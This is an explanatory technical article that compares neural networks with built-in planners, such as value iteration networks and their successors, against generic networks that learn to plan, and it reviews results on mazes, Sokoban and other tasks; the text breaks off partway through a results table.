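# Neural networks with built-in planners compared with networks that learn to plan

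## Planning, and the places where a designer can build it in

Planning, in artificial intelligence, means choosing an action by working out and evaluating the consequences of possible future actions. A chess program plans when it considers a knight move, the likely replies and its own answers to each reply. Planning that generates and compares several candidate futures, as this program does, is called search. For decades programmers wrote such procedures by hand. More recently researchers have tried to give the same ability to neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Gradient descent repeatedly changes the weights by small amounts in the direction that reduces a measured error.

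Some designers create a built-in planner by fixing the steps of a known planning algorithm into the network, or into the program around it, and using training only to fill in the contents of those steps. Others train a generic network made of standard parts, such as convolutions (small filters that slide across an image), and find that it comes to behave as if it plans. If such a network does search, the search is learned, because training put it into the weights without the design prescribing it. Comparing the two kinds is one way to find out when gradient descent produces search on its own.

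Whether a generic network can count as planning depends on the definition. Textbook definitions usually require explicit deliberation with a model of the environment. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues object that such definitions describe the mechanism but leave out its effect, which is foresight. They ask what to call a deep network that emulates a planning process almost perfectly, and they choose to judge by behaviour. The definition in the first paragraph is stricter. It treats good moves as evidence of planning, but also requires the network to compute consequences in choosing them.

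### Two puzzles

In the gridworld maze, an agent that can see the whole map moves one cell at a time from a random start to a random goal, around randomly placed obstacles. Guez and colleagues use a 32×32 grid with 12 to 24 square obstacles. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for stepping on an obstacle and −0.01 for every other step. The episode ends when the agent reaches the goal or steps on an obstacle.

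In Sokoban, a Japanese puzzle game from the early 1980s, a warehouse keeper pushes boxes onto target squares. The keeper can push only one box at a time and can't pull, so a box pushed into the wrong corner is stuck and the level is lost. Guez and colleagues use 10×10 levels with four boxes and a limit of 120 steps. The agent receives a reward of 10 for completing a level, 1 for each box it pushes onto a target, −1 for each box it pushes off one, and −0.01 for each step.

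Both puzzles use a new layout for each episode, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a list of moves. Sokoban's rewards can also mislead a short-sighted agent. Pushing a box onto the nearest target earns an immediate reward of 1, but if that box blocks the corridor to the other targets, the agent can no longer earn the 10 for finishing.

### States, rewards and values

The usual formal description of such a problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$, a reward function $R(s,a)$ and a transition function $P(s'|s,a)$, which gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. "Markov" means that the current state and action fix these probabilities, so that earlier history adds nothing. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ is a rule that maps each state to probabilities over actions. (When an agent receives only an image or a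 partial view, its policy takes that observation as input instead.)

The value of a state under a policy is the total future reward the agent can expect from there, with later rewards counting for less:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t) \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward that arrives ten steps later than another counts for about a third as much. Discounting keeps the infinite sum finite and gives the agent a reason to take the shorter of two routes.

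The two puzzles have very different states. In a gridworld with a fixed map, the state is just the agent's position, so a 32×32 grid has at most 1,024 states, and their values fit in a picture the same shape as the map. A Sokoban state also includes the position of every box. Four boxes and a player on a 10×10 board allow up to about 376 million arrangements, before walls rule many of them out, so their values cannot fit in a picture with one number per cell. Planning methods that suit the maze may therefore work poorly for Sokoban.

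### Value iteration

Write $V^*(s)$ for the highest value any policy can achieve from state $s$. These optimal values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

$$V^{*}(s) = \max_{a}\left[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, V^{*}(s')\right]$$

The value of a state, $V^*$, is the immediate reward for the best action plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the possible outcomes. An agent that has $V^*$ and a model of the next step doesn't need to look many steps ahead. It computes this sum for each action and takes the action with the largest result.

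The equation defines $V^*$ in terms of itself, and value iteration solves it by turning it into an update. Start with any guess $V_0$, for example zero everywhere, and repeat for every state:

$$V_{n+1}(s) = \max_{a}\left[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, V_n(s')\right]$$

The bracket, usually written $Q_n(s,a)$, is the current estimate of what action $a$ is worth in state $s$. Suppose a corridor has a goal at one end that gives a reward of 1 on entry, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and the small step cost ignored. After the first sweep, the cell next to the goal has value 1 and all others still have 0. After the second, the cell two steps away has 0.9, and after the third, the next one has 0.81. The influence of the goal spreads by one cell per sweep. A cell 20 steps away stays at 0 until the twentieth sweep, and until then an agent there has no reason to prefer either direction.

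Each sweep multiplies the largest remaining error by at most $\gamma$, so the estimates converge to $V^*$. Guaranteeing a tenfold reduction in error takes 22 sweeps with $\gamma = 0.9$ and 230 with $\gamma = 0.99$. The method requires a lot of computation because every sweep visits every state. Backgammon has more than $10^{20}$ states, and a computer that updated a million states per second would need about three million years for a single sweep.

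### Tree search

Tree search avoids the sweep by starting from the current state and looking only at what can follow from it. The current state is the root, each action leads to a branch, and the search passes values found deeper in the tree back to the root. The tree grows quickly with depth. With four moves available at each step, there are about a trillion possible sequences of 20 moves.

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) concentrates its search on promising branches by repeating four steps. First, it walks down the existing tree from the root, at each state choosing the action with the highest sum of its average result so far and a bonus for rarely tried actions. A common formula is $Q(s,a) + c\sqrt{\ln N(s)/N(s,a)}$, where $N$ counts visits and $c$ sets the size of the bonus. Second, when it reaches the edge of the tree, it adds a new state. Third, it estimates how good that state is. The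 basic version does this by playing on to the end with a quick, simple policy, while MuZero, a later program, uses a neural network's value estimate. Fourth, it updates the average of every action on the path with the result. When time runs out, the program plays one of the root actions, often the one with the most visits. After the environment responds, it searches again from the new state.

### With a model and without one

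Value iteration and MCTS both need a model that predicts the results of an action. In chess, the rules provide one. Where nobody can write down the rules, an agent can learn a model by training a function on experience to predict the next state, the reward or the value. The usual argument for learning a model is that there is less to learn, since the rules of chess are much simpler than the value of every chess position. The usual argument against it is that the model's mistakes carry over into the plans. Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016) note in *Value Iteration Networks* that accurate models are hard to obtain in many robotics tasks and that errors in them can severely degrade the resulting behaviour.

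Model-free training skips this step and adjusts a policy or value estimate directly from experience. Guez and colleagues train their networks in this way, with an update in the direction

$$(g_t - v(s_t))\,\nabla \log \pi(a_t|s_t)$$

Here $v(s_t)$ is the network's estimate of the value at time $t$, and $g_t$ is an estimate of the return, based largely on the rewards that actually followed. If $g_t$ is higher than $v(s_t)$, the update makes action $a_t$ more likely in similar situations, and if it is lower, less likely. No term in the formula rewards the network for predicting the next state.

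A network trained by model-free methods can still contain a planner, because "model-free" describes how the weights change during training, not what the network computes when it acts. The value iteration network of Tamar and colleagues runs an approximate form of value iteration, written as a convolution, every time it chooses a move, yet it can be trained by ordinary model-free methods or by imitating an expert. Its internal rewards and transitions form a small learned MDP, which need not match the real environment as long as planning in it produces useful moves.

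### Inductive bias, repetition and depth

A network's inductive bias is the tendency, set by its design before training, to learn some functions more easily than others. A convolution applies the same small filter at every position of an image, so whatever it learns about a wall in one corner also applies in the others. Guez and colleagues count this as a weak and common bias. Value iteration layers have a much stronger bias, toward a particular algorithm. When a strong bias fits the problem, the network needs less training data because it has less to learn. When the bias fits badly, as a map-shaped table of values does in Sokoban, the network has to learn to work around it.

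Tamar and colleagues built their network to address a weakness they saw in the reactive designs of the time, which mapped an observation to an action with no explicit planning in between. In the team's experiments, a reactive network could learn to solve a set of training mazes but generalised poorly to mazes outside the set. They concede that a reactive network could learn the best move for every possible configuration if it had enough data to cover them all, but they argue that this often takes too many resources.

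Depth also matters, because computations within a layer happen in parallel and only the next layer can use their results. A five-layer network can therefore perform at most five successive rounds of computation, each using the results of the one before. Value iteration needs successive rounds, since sweep 20 uses the output of sweep 19. A 3×3 filter also moves information by only one cell per layer, so Tamar and colleagues set the number of value iteration steps in proportion to the size of the grid. One of the reactive networks they compared with theirs had only three layers. They gave its first layer a filter as large as the whole image so that information about the goal could reach every cell, but the network was still limited to three rounds of computation.

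The number of layers limits how many rounds of computation a network can do, but a wider network can sometimes manage with fewer rounds. Suppose a layer holds a table of which pairs of cells are within one step of each other. Combining the table with itself gives the pairs within two steps, then four, then eight, and ten such rounds cover every path of up to 1,024 steps. The table needs an entry for each pair of cells, or about a million entries for a 32×32 grid. A network with few layers therefore can't solve long mazes by stepping outward from the goal, but it may still be able to solve them another way.

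Adding layers usually adds weights, and each layer has to learn its own step separately. Tying the weights avoids this by reusing the same parameters at every step. The recurrent network of Guez and colleagues runs a stack of modules several times before each action, updating its memory on each pass, or tick. With three modules and three ticks, the network performs nine module computations in sequence per action but needs parameters for only three modules. The memory also carries over between actions, so the network has 360 ticks in a 120-step Sokoban episode and can spread a long computation over many moves. Tying weights is an inductive bias toward solutions that repeat one operation, as most planning algorithms do.

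### Where the structure can sit

A designer can build planning in at several points, some of them outside the network itself. TreeQN builds a small tree of possible action sequences inside the network. MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, keeps the tree outside the network and runs Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) over a learned model. Distillation trains a network to reproduce the output of a slower procedure, in this case a search, so that the network can act without searching.

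| Where the structure sits | Example | What the designer fixes | What training supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the forward pass | Value iteration networks, TreeQN | The update rule or the tree, and its depth | The rewards, transitions and values inside it |
| In a procedure run around the network | MuZero | A tree search that consults the network many times per move | The model, policy and values that the search uses |
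| In the training target only | Distilled search | A search whose choices the network must copy | A network that reproduces them without searching |
| In repetition alone | Recurrent depth | A tied layer to run again and again | Whatever the repeated layer computes |
| Nowhere | Generic networks | Standard parts | Everything, including any search |

Some systems are hard to place in a single row. MuZero also trains its policy to match the results of its own search, so when search is switched off at play time, the network acting alone (the raw policy) belongs in the third row. The recurrent network of Guez and colleagues repeats its layers, as systems in the fourth row do, but it counts as generic because the repeated step mirrors no planning algorithm. One could fairly object that repetition is already an essential part of value iteration. This matters when such a network does well, because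 the built-in repetition may have helped.

### What a comparison can establish

If a value iteration network and a generic network solve the same share of unseen mazes after the same amount of training, the built-in planner was not necessary for that result on that task. The generic network may have learned to search, or it may have learned rules of thumb, such as heading for the goal and passing each obstacle on the side with the wider gap, which work on most mazes without any comparison of possible futures. High scores on a task that such rules can solve do not show which of the two it learned.

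If the generic network does worse, the result is also hard to interpret. The network may have been too small or trained too little, and a larger one might have caught up. The built-in planner's advantage may come from having fewer weights to fit, or from repetition, and have little to do with the particular algorithm. A slot labelled "reward" also need not contain anything like a reward after training, since gradient descent adjusts it only to make the final action correct.

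Researchers can narrow these possibilities by testing the network on harder levels than it trained on, or by checking whether extra ticks before the first move improve its play. Because these tests only measure behaviour, telling learned search from a good collection of rules also requires researchers to check whether the network's internal activity represents future moves, and whether changing that representation changes what the agent does.

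## Value iteration networks: planning as a repeated convolution

The value iteration network (VIN) uses the similarity between a sweep of value iteration and a convolutional layer. On a grid, both compute each cell's new number from the cells around it. The layer produces one output map, called a channel, per filter. Tamar and colleagues gave each action its own channel, treated the filter weights as discounted transition probabilities, and took the maximum across channels. Repeating this layer $K$ times performs $K$ sweeps. Gradients can pass through all of these operations, so ordinary training can adjust the planner's parameters by working backwards from the network's chosen move.

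### From map to move

In the maze version, the input is the agent's position and a two-channel image of the map, with one channel marking obstacles with a 1 and the other marking the goal. A small convolutional network turns the image into a reward map with one number per cell. Its first layer has 150 filters, each covering 3×3 cells, and its second layer merges their outputs. The training data do not include correct reward maps.

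The planning block starts from a value map of zeros and repeats this update:

$$Q_a^{(k)}(s)=\sum_{\delta}\left[w^{R}_{a,\delta}\,\hat R(s+\delta)+w^{V}_{a,\delta}\,V^{(k-1)}(s+\delta)\right],\qquad V^{(k)}(s)=\max_a Q_a^{(k)}(s)$$

Here $s$ is a cell, $\delta$ runs over the cell itself and its eight neighbours, and $\hat R$ is the reward map. Each action channel $a$ has nine weights $w^R$ for rewards and nine weights $w^V$ for values. After each repetition, the network stacks the new value map on the unchanged reward map and feeds both back into the same layer.

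After $K$ repetitions, the network looks up the $Q$ values at the agent's cell. Tamar and colleagues call this step attention, because choosing a move requires only a small part of the plan. A final fully connected layer converts these values into probabilities over eight moves, one for each compass direction. The planning block has ten channels in these experiments, so the channels do not correspond one to one with the moves, and the final layer has to learn how they relate. The agent's position matters only at the look-up, because the reward and value maps depend only on the obstacles and the goal. A single run of the planning block is therefore enough to choose a move for every cell on the map.

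The designer chooses a grid of states, limits each step to adjacent cells, has the block take a maximum, and sets the number of repetitions. The network learns the filters that produce the reward map, the transition weights $w^R$ and $w^V$, and the final layer. Going by the layer sizes that Tamar and colleagues list, the planning block has only 180 weights, reused at every repetition, and the whole network has about 4,300, excluding biases.

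In exact value iteration, the weights on next-state values are probabilities multiplied by $\gamma$, so none is negative and they add up to $\gamma$. The VIN doesn't enforce either condition on its convolution weights, and it has no separate parameter for the discount. Ishida (2024), in *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents*, points out that separate weights for rewards and values let the two spread across the map by different rules, so neither set can be read as the physical probability of a move.

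Tamar and colleagues mostly trained the network by imitation. They generated 5,000 random maps for each map size, computed seven shortest paths on each with an exact planner, and trained the network to predict the planner's move at every step. The prediction error reaches the reward filters only after passing back through all $K$ repetitions.

A NIPS 2016 reviewer of the paper by Tamar and colleagues doubted that "learns to plan" was the right phrase for a VIN, arguing that the planning procedure is fixed in the layers and the network learns only the model parameters for which that procedure gives useful results. The objection seems correct, and it describes a built-in planner fairly well. A VIN's success on new mazes shows that gradient descent can find a useful reward map and useful transitions when the sweep is already in place, but not whether it would have found the sweep.

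### A corridor of five cells

Take a corridor of five cells whose right-hand cell is the goal. Entering the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, every other step gives 0, and the discount is 0.9. The agent can move left or right. The exact values after each iteration are:

| Iteration | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
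| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |

The goal keeps the value 0 because nothing can follow it. Another iteration changes nothing. Filters can reproduce these steps if the "right" channel weights the right-hand neighbour's reward by 1 and its value by 0.9, and the "left" channel does the same for the left-hand neighbour.

Cell 1 is four moves from the goal, so its value stays at 0 until iteration four. With $K=3$, no information about the goal reaches the cell, and adjusting the weights in training cannot change that. Tamar and colleagues state the general rule that a goal $L$ steps away needs at least $L$ iterations.

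They used $K=10$ on 8×8 grids, 20 on 16×16 and 36 on 28×28. On an empty 28×28 grid with diagonal moves, no two cells are more than 27 steps apart, so 36 iterations leave enough room for detours around scattered obstacles. A winding maze of the same size can have much longer paths, and Ishida reports that VINs are less robust in mazes with many branches than on the obstacle maps of the original experiments.

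The choice of $K$ also affects performance in practice. In *Gated Path Planning Networks*, Lee, Parisotto and colleagues (2018) trained separate VINs with different numbers of iterations on 15×15 mazes with four possible moves. With 3×3 filters, the share of cells from which the network found a shortest path rose from 55.6% at $K=5$ to 93.4% at $K=20$, then fell to 71.2% at $K=30$. Extra sweeps cannot harm exact value iteration, so the fall probably reflects a training problem. Lee and colleagues also found that VIN results fluctuated between training epochs and depended on the random seed.

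In supplementary experiments, Tamar and colleagues tested a hierarchical VIN designed to plan long paths in fewer iterations. It first plans on a copy of the map at half resolution, where the goal's influence crosses the map in half as many steps, then passes the coarse values to a normal planning block as an extra input. On 28×28 maps, it reached 98.1% success with $K=16$, compared with 97% for the standard VIN with $K=36$.

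### The same kernel in every cell

Oddly, all cells in the design share one set of transition weights. In a real maze, "move right" takes the agent one cell to the right in open floor, but next to a wall it fails or ends the episode. Exact value iteration handles this through $P(s'|s,a)$, which can differ from state to state. The general scheme of Tamar and colleagues would let the transitions depend on the observation, but in their maze network the "right" channel weights the right-hand neighbour the same way in every cell of every map, so it cannot represent a blocked move.

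The network's internal model allows an agent to walk through walls, but the reward map can still make doing so unattractive. Tamar and colleagues plotted the rewards that a trained VIN had learned and found that they were strongly negative at obstacles, strongly positive at the goal, and slightly negative elsewhere. The resulting values increased toward the goal along routes around the obstacles.

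The wall penalty needed to keep the agent out of walls depends on the length of the detour. Suppose an agent beside a wall could reach the goal in three moves by going through it. With a discount of 0.9 and a goal reward of 1, that route is worth 0.81 minus the penalty. If the legal route takes seven moves, it is worth about 0.53, so a penalty of 0.3 is enough to keep the agent out of the wall. On a larger map where the legal route takes 15 moves, it is worth only about 0.23, while the route through the wall is still worth 0.51, so the same network would plan through the wall.

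*Value Propagation Networks* (Nardelli, Synnaeve and colleagues, 2018) identifies this as one of the main difficulties in using a VIN on larger maps than it was trained on. On maps of a fixed size, the length of a detour is limited, so the network can learn a penalty that suits the longest one, and no training example requires a larger penalty.

The shared kernel also cannot represent a terminal goal at the end of the corridor. Exact methods treat such a goal as an absorbing state, which leads only back to itself with reward 0, but a kernel that is the same everywhere cannot give one cell its own transitions. If the corridor filters run as described, with a reward map of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, the values after four iterations are 0.729, 0.81, 1.629, 1.81 and, at the goal, 1.629. These values include the reward an agent would collect again by stepping off the goal and back onto it.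 More iterations would raise the value of cell 4 to about 5.26. The error does no harm here because "right" remains the best move in all four cells, and training by imitation only penalises a wrong choice of move.

The error does sometimes matter when there are walls. Ishida and Henriques (2021), in *Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners*, trained a VIN on 4,000 mazes and checked whether it scored every legal move above every move that would hit a wall. The learned penalties failed to ensure this in 24.6% of states. Such a failure doesn't always cause a collision, since the best-scoring move may still be legal. In the same experiment, the agent often got stuck at a local peak in the value map, a cell other than the goal with a higher value than all its neighbours. Later designs, including one by Ishida and Henriques, let the network learn which moves are available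 in each cell.

### Results on unseen mazes

Tamar and colleagues compared the VIN with two feedforward networks, which pass information through their layers only once. One, a CNN, had five layers of small filters, with two pooling steps that shrink the image, and a fully connected output. The other, a fully convolutional network (FCN), had three layers, the first of which used the image-sized filters described earlier. All three networks trained on the same kind of expert data. A test run succeeded if the agent followed the network's moves to the goal on a new map without touching an obstacle.

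| Map size | VIN | CNN, five layers | FCN, three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8×8 | 99.6% | 97.9% | 97.3% |
| 16×16 | 99.3% | 87.6% | 88.3% |
| 28×28 | 97% | 74.2% | 76.6% |

The networks' success rates were nearly equal on the smallest maps, and the gap widened with size. Their accuracy on single moves was much closer. On 28×28 maps the FCN disagreed with the expert planner on 9% of moves, the VIN on 11% and the CNN on 13%, yet the FCN's routes failed nearly eight times as often as the VIN's. Tamar and colleagues attribute this to the feedforward networks learning the easily predicted moves and failing at the ones that decide whether a route works, while the VIN's errors were on less important moves. Ties may also contribute, because a grid often has several shortest paths and the count treats an equally good alternative to the expert's move as an error.

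"Value Iteration Networks" also reports how much longer the successful paths were than the shortest ones. The VIN was no better on this measure. On 16×16 maps its average excess was 0.089, against 0.06 for the CNN. These averages leave out failures, so those for the CNN and FCN probably cover easier routes.

The supplementary experiments replaced the expert with reinforcement learning, using trust region policy optimization, a model-free method that limits how far each update can change the policy. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for falling into a hole and −0.01 for any other step. An untrained agent almost never reaches the goal on a hard map, so it has little to learn from. Tamar and colleagues therefore began with goals one step away and lengthened the route by one step whenever the average return passed a threshold. On 8×8 test maps, the VIN reached the goal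 in 90.9% of runs and a CNN in 86.9%. On 16×16 maps, the VIN succeeded in 82.5% of runs and the CNN in 33.1%, although the CNN had twice as many training iterations. This CNN was even shallower, with two convolutional layers for the small maps and three for the larger ones.

The VIN did worse when trained with reinforcement learning than when trained to imitate an expert. Nardelli and colleagues, using a different reinforcement learning method, also found VINs hard to train and saw poor transfer to larger maps.

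### Mars, a pushed particle and web pages

Tamar and colleagues tested whether the network could plan from overhead photographs of Mars. They cut the images into 128×128-pixel patches and laid a 16×16 grid over each. A cell counted as an obstacle if its ground sloped by 10 degrees or more. The slopes came from elevation data that the network never received, so it had to infer steep ground from the image, with only an expert's shortest paths as examples. After training on 10,000 patches, it succeeded on 84.8% of test routes.

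For comparison, an exact planner succeeded on 90.3% when it used the predictions of a classifier trained on the true obstacle labels. The VIN came within six percentage points of that without those labels. This shows that a planner can be trained through a vision system, but not whether a generic network would have done worse, because no feedforward network was tested.

In another test, the agent used horizontal and vertical forces to push a simulated particle to a goal, and the particle could bounce off obstacles on the way. Value iteration over a table of cells cannot solve a problem with continuous positions and forces, so the VIN planned on a coarse 16×16 grid and passed a 5×5 patch of the values around the particle to a further network that chose the forces. The average final distance from the goal on 40 new layouts was 0.35 for the VIN and 0.59 for a CNN. On the 200 training layouts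 the difference was smaller, 0.30 against 0.39. Because there were few layouts to learn from, Tamar and colleagues set the initial transition weights to ordinary grid moves for this test, which gave the VIN a larger built-in advantage than it had in the mazes.

The web navigation test was the least grid-like. The agent had to follow links through Wikipedia for Schools, a children's edition with over 6,000 pages, to reach a page described by four sentences. The VIN planned on a small graph of top-level and second-level categories, which covered less than 3% of the site. The graph's links fixed the transitions, and the rewards were based on the similarity between each category page and the query. The baseline, from earlier work on the task, chose each link by comparing word features of the query, the current page and the linked pages. The VIN added its planner's output to this baseline's scores.

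Starting from the root page, the VIN succeeded on 1,030 of 2,000 queries and the baseline on 1,025, a difference well within chance. Starting from random pages, which often requires going back up the category tree first, the VIN succeeded on 346 of 4,000 queries and the baseline on 304. Tamar and colleagues call this a significant gain and attribute it to planning. The VIN's higher score fits their explanation, but the difference is only about 1.7 standard errors, treating the two results as independent samples. In a preliminary run on the full Wikipedia, the VIN's first choice of link was wrong slightly less often than the baseline's (50.6% against 52.0%), but the right link was missing from its top four more often (26.1% against 24.4%).

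The gain may be small because word features already carry much of the needed information on a site organised by topic. In this test, the designer also has to choose the small graph, how to compare its nodes with real pages, and the form of the reward. Another NIPS reviewer observed that this much background knowledge would probably be enough to write an approximate model by hand and solve it with a conventional planner.

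### Untying the weights

A 16×16 VIN performs 20 rounds of computation, compared with three or five in the feedforward networks, so any network that deep might do as well. Tamar and colleagues tested this by giving each of the 20 rounds its own weights. The untied network keeps the VIN's layout, including the maximum over channels and the reward map as an input to every layer, but can apply a different update each time. Its planning block has 3,600 weights instead of 180.

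| Share of training data | VIN success | Untied VIN success | VIN move error | Untied VIN move error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 98.2% | 91.9% | 6% | 9% |
| 50% | 99.4% | 95.2% | 5% | 7% |
| 100% | 99.3% | 95.6% | 5% | 5% |

Tying the weights helped at every amount of data, and most when data were scarce. The VIN trained on a fifth of the examples outperformed the untied network trained on all of them. This supports the claim that repeating one update is a useful inductive bias for mazes.

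Trained on a fifth of the data, the untied network succeeded on 91.9% of the 16×16 maps, compared with 87.6% for the CNN and 88.3% for the FCN, both trained on the full set. With all the data, it was eight points ahead of the CNN, and tying the weights added less than four points more. Most of the VIN's advantage at this size therefore came from something other than repeating the same update, possibly the extra depth, the filters that pass information between neighbours without shrinking the map, or the maximum step. The experiment changed only the tying, so it cannot separate these possible causes.

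The FCN's first layer alone has about 900,000 weights on 28×28 maps, roughly 200 times as many as the whole VIN, so the FCN had far more weights to fit from the same examples.

The missing comparison is with a generic recurrent network that repeats a standard layer as many times as the VIN repeats its own, with no slot for rewards and no maximum over actions. One of the NIPS reviewers similarly complained that the results did not rule out the VIN working as just another very deep network. Tamar and colleagues' best reply is their pictures of the learned rewards and values, which look like a planner's, but a few pictures don't show how well a recurrent network without those features would score. Guez and colleagues later compared a generic recurrent network with a VIN and found that the two performed nearly equally well on a large gridworld, while the generic network did far better in Sokoban.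 Lee and colleagues described the VIN as a recurrent convolutional network with an unusual maximum step, and replaced that step with a standard recurrent update.

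## Changing the value iteration layer: looser updates, richer models, more depth

The VIN repeats one layer with the same weights, takes a maximum over action channels, uses the same transition weights for every cell, and keeps only one number per cell in memory. Tamar and colleagues varied the weight sharing between repeats. Other researchers have since changed the other choices, usually to make the network easier to train or to solve longer mazes. Their results help show which choices matter, although most of these studies changed several at once.

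### Replacing the maximum with an LSTM

Lee and colleagues asked whether a path planner needs the VIN's structure at all. They began by writing its update as a single line:

$$V^{(k)}_{i,j}=\max_a\left(W^R_a R_{[i,j,3]}+W^V_a V^{(k-1)}_{[i,j,3]}\right)$$

Here $R_{[i,j,3]}$ is the 3×3 patch of the reward map around cell $(i,j)$, and $V_{[i,j,3]}$ is the same patch of the value map. A standard recurrent network also multiplies its input and previous memory by weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. The VIN is unusual in using a maximum over channels as that function, keeping one number in memory per cell, and limiting each cell to its immediate neighbours.

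Plain recurrent networks are hard to train over many steps, because the gradient tends to shrink or grow at each one. The long short-term memory (LSTM), a standard recurrent unit, reduces this problem with learned gates that control how much of its memory changes at each step. Lee and colleagues put an LSTM in place of the maximum:

$$h^{(k)}_{i,j},\,c^{(k)}_{i,j}=\mathrm{LSTM}\left(\sum_a\left(W^R_a R_{[i,j,F]}+W^h_a h^{(k-1)}_{[i,j,F]}\right),\ c^{(k-1)}_{i,j}\right)$$

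The vector $h$ is a cell's output, $c$ is its memory and $F$ is the width of the filter. The Gated Path Planning Network (GPPN) keeps the grid, the local filters and the tied weights, but it doesn't compare actions, and no part of it has to store a value. In their experiments, Lee and colleagues also stopped feeding the reward map into every step, because including it made little difference. The GPPN is close to the generic recurrent network that was missing from the original VIN experiments.

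They trained both networks on 15×15 mazes, labelled with the best moves. An algorithm carved a fully connected maze, then deleted each wall with a probability chosen at random for that maze, so some mazes were winding and others nearly open. The VIN had 600 channels and the GPPN had only 150 hidden units, to offset the extra weights in an LSTM's gates. The table gives the share of starting positions from which each network found a shortest path, using the best filter width and iteration count for each.

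| Allowed moves | Training mazes | VIN | GPPN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four directions | 10,000 | 90.3% | 97.8% |
| Four directions | 25,000 | 93.9% | 99.2% |
| Four directions | 100,000 | 97.3% | 99.9% |
| Eight directions | 10,000 | 88.1% | 97.6% |
| Eight directions | 25,000 | 96.3% | 98.8% |
| Eight directions | 100,000 | 97.1% | 99.7% |
| Forward, or turn by 90 degrees | 10,000 | 97.5% | 98.0% |
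| Forward, or turn by 90 degrees | 25,000 | 98.4% | 99.3% |
| Forward, or turn by 90 degrees | 100,000 | 98.9% | 99.9% |

Lee and colleagues tested whether the VIN's stronger inductive bias helped most when training examples were scarce. Surprisingly, when the agent could move in four or eight directions, the GPPN's lead was largest with the smallest training set, 10,000 mazes. With turning moves, the gap was small at every training set size, and slightly smaller with less data. They suggest that the VIN's structure may not help generalisation, or that it may help but the difficulty of training the VIN hides the benefit.

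There is good evidence that the VIN was hard to train. In seven runs with identical settings on four-direction mazes, it averaged 85.8% with a standard deviation of 6.6 points, while the GPPN averaged 98.9% with a standard deviation of 0.2. But with turning moves, the VIN's scores varied less between runs than the GPPN's, and Lee and colleagues could not explain why the VIN did so well there.

The GPPN also worked better with wide filters than the VIN did. On the four-direction mazes, widening the filters from 3×3 to 11×11 lowered the VIN's best score from 93.4% to 87.6% and raised the GPPN's from 97.6% to 99.2%. With 11×11 filters and only five iterations, the GPPN reached 93.0%, about the same as the best VIN, which used 20 iterations.

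An 11×11 filter carries information five cells per iteration, so the GPPN does not have to be doing anything like a sweep of value iteration. Lee and colleagues ran exact value iteration, with the true transitions, on the same mazes. With 20 iterations, it found shortest paths from 94.2% of positions in the four-direction mazes. The GPPN did better with the same number of iterations, because 20 iterations of exact value iteration cannot reach goals more than 20 steps away. Since exact value iteration still succeeded from 94.2% of positions, most test positions were within 20 steps of their goals, and a network could score well on average while failing on nearly every long path.

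### Transitions that depend on the cell

Other researchers made the VIN resemble value iteration more closely. Nardelli and colleagues dropped the assumption that a move works the same way in every cell. In their Value Propagation network (VProp), a small convolutional network reads the map and assigns each cell a reward for entering it, a cost for leaving it, and a propagation value $p$ between 0 and 1. The repeated layers have no weights of their own. A stricter version, MVProp, uses the following update, where $(i',j')$ ranges over the neighbours of cell $(i,j)$:

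$$v^{(k)}_{i,j}=\max\left(v^{(k-1)}_{i,j},\ \max_{(i',j')}\left[r_{i,j}+p_{i,j}\left(v^{(k-1)}_{i',j'}-r_{i,j}\right)\right]\right)$$

Suppose the goal has $r=1$, all other cells have $r=0$, and $p$ is 0.9 in open cells and 0 in walls. An open cell then takes 0.9 times the value of its best neighbour, while a wall stays at 0 whatever lies behind it. If the legal route to the goal is 15 moves long, the first cell along it has a value of about 0.23, which is still above the wall's 0. The legal route always has a higher value than the wall, however long it is, so the network avoids the problem that a fixed wall penalty causes on larger maps. The goal's value also stays at 1, whereas in a VIN it grows with each iteration.

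Nardelli and colleagues trained both versions by reinforcement learning, without expert demonstrations, and report that they generalised to maps much larger than those in training. But the design is narrower than a VIN's. It assumes deterministic moves and a known correspondence between actions and neighbouring cells, so the designer supplies much of what a VIN has to learn.

More structure doesn't guarantee better results. Lee and colleagues tried Hyper-VIN, a variant that uses the map to predict separate convolution weights for each cell. Hyper-VIN can represent exact value iteration, but gradient descent didn't find that solution. Over seven runs on four-direction mazes, the model averaged 75.1%, about ten points below the ordinary VIN and nineteen below exact value iteration.

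### Hundreds of layers

A maze with a 200-step path needs far more than 20 or 30 iterations, but simply adding iterations makes a VIN fail. In *Highway Value Iteration Networks*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested VINs on 25×25 mazes in which the agent moves forward or turns. With 150 layers (iterations), the VIN solved only 0.2% of even the mazes with short paths. One likely cause is the maximum over actions, which passes gradient back only through the highest-valued action in each cell. At a depth of 300, the VIN selected the same internal action at every layer.

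Highway VIN groups the layers into blocks, each starting with an ordinary VIN update. During training, the later layers in a block use a randomly chosen action for each cell instead of taking the maximum, which spreads the gradient over more of the network. After training, they use the best action. A "filter gate" compares each result with the output of the ordinary update and keeps the larger, which discards random choices that lowered a value. An "aggregate gate" then takes a weighted average over the block's layers, giving gradients a shortcut past most of them. The underlying algorithm provably converges to the optimal values whatever actions the extra layers take, as long as the filter's maximum is kept.

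| Network | Layers | Paths of 1–60 steps | 60–130 steps | 130–230 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIN | 30 | 98.8% | 49.3% | 3.0% |
| VIN | 60 | 96.5% | 48.3% | 7.9% |
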